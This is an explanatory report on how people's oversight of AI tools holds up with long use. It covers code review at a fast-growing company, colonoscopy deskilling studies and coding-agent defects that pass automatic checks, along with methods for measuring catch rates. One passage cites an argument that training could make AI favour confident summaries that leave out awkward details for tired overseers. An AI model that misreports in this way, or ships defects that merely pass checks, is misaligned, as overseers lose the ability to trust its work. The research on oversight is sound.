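The ranking depends on the task, so a single product may need different comparisons for different parts of the work. If the same programmer were approving an agent's commands as it ran, many errors would show up within seconds and she would have little time to respond. Airline automation and rail signaling would then rank higher.

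The mammography case is a reason to distrust code review studies in which programmers finish their own review before seeing an AI tool's suggestions. A company would learn more by counting the serious flaws that reach customers in ordinary work. But the comparison is imperfect, because the older software only marked images that a radiologist was reading anyway, whereas the AI agent writes the code itself.

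The Swedish trial shows a more serious limit. Its software would get nearly the same scores as the older software, because the images, patients and radiologists' training are much alike, but the results were very different. A close match on these features is therefore not enough to predict how a new tool will perform.

A comparison can still disprove a general rule. The signalers are a counterexample to the claim that people always stop intervening once automation is reliable, and the older mammography software is a counterexample to the claim that gains in early studies carry over to ordinary practice. Comparisons can also suggest what to measure, such as whether people who notice a problem then handle it correctly. But they can't provide numerical estimates for AI. For example, the 90.5% override rate among doctors who saw the most kidney alerts is no basis for estimating how many warnings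 programmers will ignore.

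## What studies of AI users over time have found

Past technologies can suggest what might happen to oversight as AI tools mature, but confirming it requires studies of people using AI. The most informative studies measure the same people repeatedly. Comparisons of new and long-standing users are weaker because the two groups may have differed from the start. Repeated surveys that draw a new sample each time, such as Stack Overflow's, can show that developers as a group trust AI less than they did, but not whether any particular developer does. A single session can't show change over months, but if researchers assign the conditions at random, it can be the best evidence of what makes people check AI output more or less.

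### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into the product, usually after a colleague has reviewed them.

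The company reached the goal in ten months. Total pull requests roughly tripled from early 2025 levels, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
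| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, so these percentages don't necessarily mean that reviewers became less careful. If the company had 100 pull requests at first and 310 by the end, the number with a human comment would have risen from 39 to about 65, and the number that nobody reviewed from 11 to about 99.

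When He and colleagues compared each developer's reviewing before and after that developer started using AI, silent approvals also rose faster than commented reviews, so changes in staff can't explain the whole pattern. A shortage of time explains it better than fading attention, since commenting per reviewer held steady. Some of the decline was deliberate, because late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

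Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those labeled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the goal was announced, they received about 9% more comments. But comments are an imperfect sign of care, because a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add, or comment on a variable's name and miss a security flaw.

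He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not rush to fix AI-written code soon after merging it. But a steady share of a much larger total still means more failures. People also undo only the changes they know are faulty, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company placed no limits on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may not be able to double their output as it did.

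### Whether doctors lose skill after using AI

Relying on AI could also make people worse at the task itself, and so less able to spot the AI's mistakes. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill among doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centers introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The centers were taking part in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others.

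Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Three months is too short for doctors to have reached mature, routine use of the software. It also seems too short for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to forget how to recognize an adenoma. If AI caused the fall, a change in effort is a more likely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

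But the fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centers used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

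Chance may also have contributed to the fall in detection rates, which was largest at the centers where rates had been highest. Unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. About two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) adds that it isn't clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to colonoscopy without AI. She also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can tell whether they hurried.

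If the fall was real, a trial whose comparison group is doctors used to AI but working without it could report a benefit even if patients were no better off than before AI was introduced. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it, so the software appeared to help. But before they had any AI, they had found adenomas in 28.4%, although the difference between that rate and 25.3% was not statistically significant.

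### Later studies of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They analyzed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

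| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but one almost as large is possible. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

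Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped by the last measurement. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), counts against this explanation. A hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and sent patients to both kinds of room for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, although the hospital used AI throughout. But the doctors may have been improving for other reasons over those years, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

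Differences in what the researchers counted may explain more of the disagreement. The Polish study included adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one left out small polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI might therefore have missed more small growths but found the serious ones as often as before. Both studies could then be right. This is a guess, because the Polish data included only about 90 advanced adenomas. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent.

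All three studies measured how well doctors work without AI, which matters most when the software is unavailable. The results don't show how well doctors oversee the software. A doctor whose unaided detection rate has fallen may still notice most of the adenomas the software misses, or she may look only where the software has marked.

### When a reliable assistant starts giving wrong answers

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested what people do when a helpful assistant starts giving false answers. They asked 917 people questions about three topics, including the 2025 Louvre robbery, and gave them videos containing the answers. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For one group, the assistant answered correctly for two rounds, then gave plausible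 but false answers in the third.

In that third round, participants who had an assistant but hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of answers right, around 30 percentage points lower than people who hadn't watched it and had no assistant. Watching it limited the loss to 5 to 9 points. Participants' confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5, with or without an assistant and whether or not the assistant was right.

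People rarely asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video. With an accurate assistant, they did so for about 8% of questions on short videos and 10% on long ones. With a misleading assistant, the shares rose to 16% and 14%. The false answers therefore made some people suspicious, but most accepted them.

Over three rounds in a session of about 20 minutes, the share of questions that people took straight to the assistant, without watching the relevant part of the video, rose by about 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. Relying on it more was reasonable, because it had been right so far. An accurate assistant saved people time and made those who skipped the video far more likely to answer correctly. They also had little to lose if an answer about the Olympic rings was wrong. The experiment shows that a short run of correct answers is enough to leave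 people exposed to a sudden failure, but it can't show whether a year of correct answers would leave them more exposed.

### Catching an agent's hidden mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had more chance to learn from their mistakes. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but violated one of the task's requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the check did not prove the code was correct.

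Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%.

This is some of the clearest evidence that people can get better at overseeing an agent, but everyone received the feedback, so the improvement may have come partly from practice with the tasks. Feedback this quick is also rare outside a laboratory.

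A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

Prior experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many silent defects people fixed, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study was probably too small to detect a modest benefit from experience with agents, but it doesn't support the idea that people who use agents a lot learn to catch the agents' mistakes. It also suggests that loss of skill could weaken oversight, because a programmer who lets an agent write all her code may gradually lose the knowledge she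 needs to check it.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the strongest case for decline, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." It relies on earlier research and presents no new data.

The argument starts, like Bainbridge's, with lost practice. People who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence, question a claim or work through a problem, so they get worse at all three. People who learn the task with AI may never develop these skills. Agents also produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can follow, so overseers rely on shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

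The AI may then adapt to its tired overseers. Developers often train and evaluate AI on people's approval. Someone who has stopped reading carefully will approve a confident summary that leaves out an awkward detail, and if developers count that approval as success, training will favor similar summaries. Later versions would then be harder to oversee, even for people whose skills had not declined.

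This feedback loop is the most worrying part of the argument because it could affect every user of a system at once, including newcomers. It is also the most speculative, since Mitchell and colleagues describe how it could happen but don't show that it has. There is better evidence for the shortcuts, but in their first session with the tool, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants accepted defective code that had passed its check, so people don't need months of use to start taking shortcuts.

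Requiring people to stop and review may not help much. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature-review tool that pauses at certain points until the researcher makes a decision. Researchers can click without reading, and about a third of users said they would trust the tool without further checking.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorize as they happen. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but people can get better at hard tasks. The other reply, that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up, is more persuasive, because someone who has learned where one version fails may look for errors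 in the wrong places after an update.

### The argument that people adapt

People may instead check less because they have learned what needs checking. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and several described checking selectively. One said of high-priority work, "I will not directly use the output the AI gives me," but accepted AI output more readily when little was at stake. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

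Pyae's survey of frequent chatbot users suggests that people focus their checking on output where mistakes matter. When asked what they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Suppose an event planner checks everything a chatbot gives her at first, but after a year she has stopped checking its suggestions for party themes and still checks every price and date. A log of her work would show a steep fall in verification, even though she still catches nearly all the errors that could cost her money.

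That survey found no detectable link between trust and checking, which also weakens the assumption that checking must fade as trust grows. Pyae argues that frequent users check answers routinely, without distrusting the chatbot. If so, they could keep checking even after a long run of correct answers. But Pyae surveyed people only once, so the survey can't show how long such routines last. It also can't distinguish people with a settled habit from people who check because they are still unsure of the chatbot.

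Some of the evidence from longer studies also suggests that people adapt. Reviewers at the software company kept commenting under a much heavier load, and most doctors in Norway did about as well without AI, on average, as they had before using it. But neither study shows people learning where AI fails. The best evidence of that is the improvement after feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and the people with the most experience of agents showed no sign of having learned the same lesson on their own.

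Both views can be right about different people. Some interviewees chose when to check, but others described lapses they might not notice at the time. One said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." The same person might also sensibly stop checking party themes and then stop checking prices without deciding to.

### Why the findings disagree

The widest gap is between what people report and what they do. About two-thirds of Pyae's respondents said they double-check information before acting on it, while Møller and colleagues' participants checked the assistant's answers against the video for no more than about one question in six. Some of this gap arises because Pyae asked about information that people were going to act on, while nobody in the video experiment had to act on the answers. People who double-check only when something looks odd can also truthfully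 say that they double-check.

Self-reports collected repeatedly from the same people may still reveal changes in care that a comparison between people would miss. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend more time on the tasks than others. But when people reported being more thorough than usual, they tended to have spent longer on the task and were more likely to have fixed the silent defect.

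Findings about decline also depend on whether researchers count checks per output or per person. At the software company, the share of code changes with a human comment nearly halved, but the typical reviewer commented as often as before. The first figure is more useful to an employer worried about faulty code, and the second to a psychologist studying whether attention fades.

The hardest gap to close is between studies that last and studies that know where the errors are.

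| Study | Time covered | What the researchers counted | Did they know which AI outputs were wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okumura and colleagues | 3 years | Adenomas found without AI | No |
| He and colleagues | 28 months | Human reviews of code | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | About 1 to 2 years per doctor | Polyps found before, during and after AI use | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 6 months | Adenomas found without AI | No |
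| Dissanayake and colleagues | One session | Silent defects fixed | Yes |
| Møller and colleagues | One session | Correct answers, and checks against the video | Yes |

Only the first three studies followed people for around a year or longer, and none of them measured how often people caught AI errors. The two experiments that could measure this each ended the day they began. The software company's review counts would look the same whether a reviewer had become twice as good or half as good at spotting serious flaws in AI-written code by April 2026.

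## Measuring change over time and projecting it

The most useful study of AI oversight would plant errors in a tool's output and follow its users for years. Even then, the share of planted errors that users catch could fall because they grew careless with experience, because the tool or the workload changed, or because less careful people joined.

### Tenure, date and cohort

A person's tenure is the date of measurement minus the date they started, and their start date determines their cohort. No study can therefore change tenure, date or cohort while holding the other two fixed. For example, if a company measures the share of AI answers that its staff check, it can't compare staff with different tenures on the same date without also comparing different cohorts.

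| Started in | Checked in 2024 | Checked in 2025 | Checked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 2025 | | 60% | 50% |
| 2026 | | | 60% |

The obvious explanation is that people check 10 percentage points less with each year of experience, but other explanations fit every figure just as well:

| Explanation | Effect of each year of experience | Effect of each calendar year | Effect of starting a year later |
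|---|---|---|---|
| Staff get used to the tool | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Workloads grow, and each year's recruits are more careful | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Staff get used to the tool fast, managers press for more checking, and each year's recruits are less careful | −20 | +10 | −10 |

A little algebra shows why. Let *t* be the year of measurement and *k* the year a person started. If *a*, *p* and *c* are the yearly effects of tenure, date and cohort, then:

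**share checked = constant + a(t − k) + pt + ck = constant + (a + p)t + (c − a)k**

We can estimate *a + p* (−10 here) and *c − a* (+10) from the data, but not *a*, *p* or *c* separately. If we add any number to *a* and *c* and subtract it from *p*, the fit doesn't change. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows this for the same problem with people's ages.

All three explanations give the same forecast while every trend continues, but their forecasts differ once a trend stops. If the tool, the workload and the managers' demands all stayed the same after 2026, the people who started in 2024 would check 30% of answers in 2027 under the first explanation in the table, 40% under the second and 20% under the third.

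Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. According to *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009), any dataset fits a range of estimates equally well, so the data alone can't determine which is right. Anthropic expects time to help it tell whether long-standing Claude users have learned from experience or were different from the start. More months of data will at least show who quits, but new models will also arrive during those months, so users' experience and the product will keep changing together.

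Assumptions about the direction of effects can narrow the range. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, used this approach to study who was not using the internet. In the company's case, if neither experience nor the passing years make people check more, each year of experience must lower checking by between 0 and 10 points. If later recruits are also no more careful than earlier ones, the answer must be exactly 10. That exact figure depends on the last assumption, which the company can't test with the same data. Zhang and Ma warn that some standard statistical models contain assumptions of this kind that are easy to miss, so a paper that reports a single answer may still depend on one.

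Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady ones, because only the straight-line parts of the three trends get mixed together. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) used this fact to study a platform where newer users practiced differently, a difference the paper links to AI. If everyone's habits had been shifting, established users should also have moved toward the new pattern, perhaps abruptly when a new AI came out. Neither the 733 users who joined before AI nor the 775 who joined during the transition moved toward it, so the difference seems to have come from the newcomers. The test can't show whether AI changed the newcomers' habits or attracted a different kind of person.

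### Following people and staggering their start

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by planning the study before people get the tool. The simplest design follows a *panel*, a group of people who are measured repeatedly. Researchers recruit people who haven't yet used the tool, measure their catch rate at fixed intervals, and record the model, default and workload each time. Newcomers can't affect the result, but the effects of experience and date are still hard to separate, because everyone in the panel gains experience while the product changes.

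A panel also needs to account for people who leave. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a streaming service that adds advertisements. The advertisements drove people away and total clicks over time fell, but the change looked harmless because clicks per active user rose at first and then returned almost to normal. A study of oversight should likewise report how many people have stopped using the tool, along with the catch rate of those who remain.

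Staggered starts separate experience from date. A hospital that plans to give 600 nurses an AI summarizer could proceed like this:

1. Randomly assign each nurse to start in January, April or July.
2. In September, give all of them the same version and plant the same kinds of errors in their summaries.
3. Compare the catch rates of nurses with eight, five and two months' experience.

Because chance decided who started when, the three groups should be alike on average. The hospital tests everyone in the same month, so the date can't explain a difference between them. In the algebra above, random assignment sets *c* to zero, so we can work out *a* from *c − a*.

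This works less well if the tool changes quickly. The July group learned on a newer version than the January group did, and people may keep the habits they formed on their first version. Nurses who started in July may also have heard from colleagues which summaries to distrust. Testing again in December would help, because the July group would then have five months' experience, the same as the April group had in September. A large difference between those two results would mean something other than experience matters.

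### Keeping some people on the old version

A *holdout group* is a small, randomly chosen share of users whom a company keeps on the old default or model when it introduces a new one. Comparing them with the other users on the same dates shows what the change did. Facebook and other platforms run thousands of experiments a day. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that these platforms keep a group away from all of the changes to measure their cumulative effect over a longer period.

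Each person has to stay in the same group throughout. In the experiment behind Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), anyone who received the change on day 1 still received it on day 78, which gave people time to adapt. But Google counted anyone who logged out or reset their browser as a new user, so some apparent newcomers had already seen the change. To check whether this mattered, Google also looked at only the user IDs and cookies that predated the experiment. An employer can avoid the problem by tracking people by their staff accounts.

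Keeping some customers on the old version is harder to justify when the new one is safer. A company that believes its new default stops dangerous commands more often shouldn't leave thousands of customers on the old one for a year to get a cleaner comparison. It could keep the group small, limit it to low-stakes work, and decide in advance what result would end the test. The old version may also become unavailable if the developer retires the model.

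If no users can be kept on the old model, researchers may still be able to estimate an update's effect by comparing people who use the tool for different tasks, as *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) proposes. Suppose an update improves coding much more than writing. If a better model makes people use the tool more, coders' use should change more than writers', while a marketing campaign or a holiday would affect both groups. On synthetic data with a known answer, the method recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect before a correction for measurement error, compared with 63% for an approach that ignored model versions. The same comparison could be used to study how much users check the output, but it would fail if coders' habits were already changing faster than writers'.

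### How Google measured what users had learned

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether showing people more or worse ads changed how they responded to later ones. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain why this is hard to measure with an ordinary A/B test, which randomly gives some users the existing version (A) and others a new one (B). The difference between the groups may change over several months because users have learned, but also because of the season or other updates to the system. The effect of this learning is usually much smaller than that of the new version itself, and the team found it basically impossible to remove the other influences with statistical models.

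The team changed the experiment instead. After giving the two groups different versions for months, it gave both the same one. Any remaining difference had to come from the groups' earlier experience. This worked reliably, but nobody saw a result until the end.

To follow learning as it happened, the team added a comparison with freshly exposed users:

1. Give one random group version B every day. Google tracked browsers, which it recognized by a small file called a cookie.
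2. Keep a large pool of other browsers on version A.
3. Each day, draw a new random sample from the pool and give it version B for that day only.
4. Compare that day's sample with the group that has had version B all along.

Both groups see the same version on the same day, so season and system updates affect them equally. They differ only in how long they have seen version B:

**learned effect on day t = result for long-exposed users − result for freshly exposed users**

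Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people who had seen poor ads became less likely to click on later ones, an effect the team calls ads blindness, and people who had seen good ads became more likely to click. They attribute the change to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages behind them. In ten experiments, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level. A short test might have suggested that more ads meant more money. The long studies led Google to cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, which the team reports was good for both users and the business.

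The method works well for measuring oversight. Suppose an insurer gives 300 claims handlers AI summaries for six months while 700 others work without them. On test day, 100 of the 700 get summaries too, and the insurer plants the same errors in both groups' summaries. If the long-exposed handlers catch 35% of the errors and the newly exposed ones catch 55%, six months of use has lowered the catch rate by 20 points, regardless of how the workload changed. The next test needs a different 100 people, since the first 100 are no longer new to the summaries.

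Clicking on an ad takes no training, however, while someone on their first day with an AI tool may miss errors because they are still learning the interface. A short practice session would reduce this problem. Tools that adapt to their users create another: if an assistant remembers six months of a handler's corrections, that handler and a newly exposed one are using different products, even on the same day. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studies how to measure learning on such platforms.

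### Microsoft's simpler estimate

Google's design needs a large pool of users and a system that can draw a new sample every day. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, developed a method at Microsoft that works with an ordinary A/B test. If *T* is the average result in the group with the new feature and *C* is the average in the group without it, then:

**learned effect by week t = (T in week t − T in week 1) − (C in week t − C in week 1)**

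Suppose staff who review AI drafts catch 60% of planted errors in their first month and 45% in their sixth, while a group reviewing colleagues' drafts goes from 62% to 57%. The AI group fell by 15 points and the other group by 5, so the estimated learned effect is −10 points. The remaining 5 points of the AI group's drop probably came from something that affected both groups, such as a busy season.

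A Microsoft test shows how a novelty effect can look like success. The company replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com home page with one that opened its Mail app, and clicks rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people kept clicking because they expected Outlook.com, then stopped once they learned what the button did. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying more people.

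In another test, with about 300,000 users in each group, an app showed one group a special page after an update. That group viewed the regular page 5.1% less than the other group over the first three days. By the third week the gap was 1.2%, small enough to be due to chance.

The method counts anything that affects only one group over time as learning, even when it isn't. If a model update in month five makes errors in the AI drafts harder to spot, the lower catch rate looks like a change in the reviewers. Google's comparison avoids this problem because both of its groups see the updated drafts.

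Which method is more precise depends on how people enter the experiment. Microsoft's method was more precise in simulations by Sadeghi and colleagues, but less precise in simulations by Simionato and colleagues, where people joined throughout the test and Microsoft's formula ignored everyone who joined late. Combining the comparisons from all the start dates produced confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's method. Both sets of simulations used effects that faded along the same type of curve the researchers later fitted, so the methods will probably do less well with real users.

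### Planting errors

These designs show why a catch rate changed, but they require a way to measure it. Airports have long experience with planted errors. Their software occasionally inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

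The screeners knew that the airport tested them with planted images, but not which bags contained them. An employer that plants errors in AI output should likewise tell staff that tests will happen and how it will use the results, and it should reveal each planted error as soon as the person has decided. The software must also remove the error before anyone acts on it, since a planted error in a drug dose could harm a patient. Some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their results, which gives screeners a reason to look for planted images in particular.

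The airport also tested screeners by sending people through with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower share than for planted images. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. Planted errors can therefore make oversight look better than it is. They are still useful for comparisons, because screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items.

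A random sample of an AI tool's output that experts have checked from scratch is a better source of realistic errors than the list of mistakes users have reported. Users report only the mistakes they notice, which are probably easier to spot than average.

**Rarity.** The airport planted images in about 2.9% of bags, partly to counteract the low-prevalence effect, so planted images were far more common than real bombs. An employer who wants to measure the ordinary catch rate should plant errors much less often than real ones occur. If 1% of outputs contain real errors, planting errors in another 0.1% would raise the catch rate of the ideal reviewer described earlier only from about 10% to 11%.

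**Sample size.** For a margin of error *m* with 95% confidence, the number of planted errors needed to estimate a catch rate *d* is:

**n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m²**

Estimating a catch rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 planted errors (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009). If 0.1% of outputs contain a planted error, staff would have to review 384,000 outputs. A small firm may have to accept a wider margin, test for longer or pool its results with other firms.

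The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but a careless person who misses one error is likely to miss others. If each person sees ten planted errors and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the number of trials needed rises from 384 to about 730. Detecting a change takes even more trials, with about 1,350 independent trials needed in each round for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7%.

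Testing individuals is rarely practical outside airports. Buser and colleagues found that distinguishing good screeners from poor ones with the minimum recommended reliability took 93 to 189 planted images per screener, depending on the half-year. They advise a higher standard, which requires more images, when the result has consequences for the screener.

The airport's results also count against the idea that catch rates always fall over time. Screeners spend years watching for rare events, but they caught a growing share of planted images over the four years, while receiving regular tests and immediate feedback. They may have become more skilled, the airport may have selected better people, or they may have come to recognize the images, since the airport could replace as few as 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

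### A projection with invented numbers

Estimates of the number of uses, the error rate and the catch rate are enough to project how many errors will get through. The figures below are invented, but they describe a plausible course for a successful tool, with far more use, fewer errors per use and less checking.

| | Early use | Mature use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 1 million | 100 million | × 100 |
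| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% | × 0.1 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 10% | |
| Share of errors missed | 50% | 90% | × 1.8 |
| Errors that get through | 5,000 | 90,000 | × 18 |
| Errors that get through per use | 0.5% | 0.09% | × 0.18 |

Each use becomes more than five times as safe, but the total number of errors that get through rises eighteenfold. Someone deciding whether to use the tool would care more about the risk per use, and a regulator or insurer would care more about the total.

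Growth in use matters most here. If the number of uses alone had stayed at its early level, 900 errors would get through. If the catch rate alone had stayed at 50%, 50,000 errors would get through. If the error rate alone had stayed at 1%, 900,000 would.

A fall in the catch rate can do only limited damage when people already miss half the errors. If staff stopped checking altogether, the number of missed errors in mature use would rise from 90,000 to 100,000. Raising the catch rate could make a much bigger difference, since a rate of 95% would bring the number back to 5,000. An automated check might achieve that, but people who now catch 10% probably won't.

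The answer also depends on how uncertain each input is. The next table varies one input at a time around the mature figures.

| Input | Range | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 30 million to 300 million | 27,000 to 270,000 |
| Error rate | 0.05% to 0.3% | 45,000 to 270,000 |
| Catch rate | 40% to 5% | 60,000 to 95,000 |

The number of errors that get through ranges from 9,000, if all three inputs take their best values, to 855,000, if all three take their worst. Both extremes are unlikely if a more reliable tool attracts more use and receives less checking, as it probably will. Combining the lowest error rate with the most use and the least checking gives about 143,000 errors, while combining the highest error rate with the least use and the most checking gives 54,000. The total is therefore less uncertain than the separate ranges suggest, but only if the inputs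 move together in this way.

### How far to extend a curve

Google's team found that users' responses moved toward a new level along an exponential curve, and Sadeghi and colleagues suggest fitting one to estimate where a change will end. Applied to oversight, the curve is:

**catch rate at time t = γ + αe^(−βt)**

Here γ is the level at which the catch rate settles, α is the distance it has to fall, and β is how fast it falls. Suppose staff catch 50% of planted errors in December, 40% in March and 34% in June. The second fall is 60% of the first. If each later fall is also 60% of the one before, the catch rate will settle at 25%.

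This estimate is very sensitive to the June result. If that result had been 36%, the same calculation would project an eventual catch rate of 33%, and if it had been 32%, the projected rate would fall to zero. With 384 planted errors, the margin of error around 34% is almost 5 points, so the data can't distinguish between these outcomes. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend running an experiment for longer when users are still adapting. Here, a fourth or fifth measurement would help far more than a better formula.

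A curve also describes how people approach a new level under particular conditions. If a company changes the default or the model, that level, people's starting point, or both may change. A curve fitted to how often Claude Code's users approved each action in early 2026 would have been useless after the default changed. Google could predict how people would respond to a range of changes in its ads system, but it found changes to the user interface much harder to understand, and a new default is more like an interface change.

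The projection should therefore stop at the change. If the company keeps a holdout group on the old version, it can measure the effect of the change. Otherwise, it has to measure again soon afterward and start a new curve.

Within a period of stable conditions, the date for measuring again should depend on how soon the answer could affect a decision. Suppose the company's safety plan needs staff to catch at least 25% of errors. In June the confidence interval runs from 29% to 39%, and between March and June the catch rate fell by 2 points a month. If it keeps falling that fast from the bottom of the interval, it will reach 25% in two months:

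**months until the next test = (29 − 25) / 2 = 2**

The company could then report that it expects a catch rate between 25% and 39% in August if the model, the default and the workload stay the same. The upper figure assumes that the rate falls no further. The company would test again in August, or immediately if the model, the default or the workload changed.

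## Which safety evaluations depend on how people behave

A company can schedule another test if it knows its safety plan depends on staff catching errors. Many published safety evaluations also depend on how users behave, but this is harder to see. The table sorts evaluations by how much their conclusions rely on user behavior.

| Evaluation | Reliance on user behavior | What should hold in mature use | What needs new evidence |
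|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the model alone | Low, unless the conclusion assumes that someone is watching | What the same version does with the same instructions and tools | Whether anyone would notice it doing harm |
| Trial of people using a model | High | The effect on similar people doing similar tasks with the same version | The effect after long use, or on people with different skills |
| Test of a product with human approval built in | Very high | Whether the prompt tells a careful person enough to refuse | How often people are careful |
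| Monitoring after release | Varies with who or what detects the problems | What happened in the accounts and months covered | Problems nobody detected, and accounts left out |

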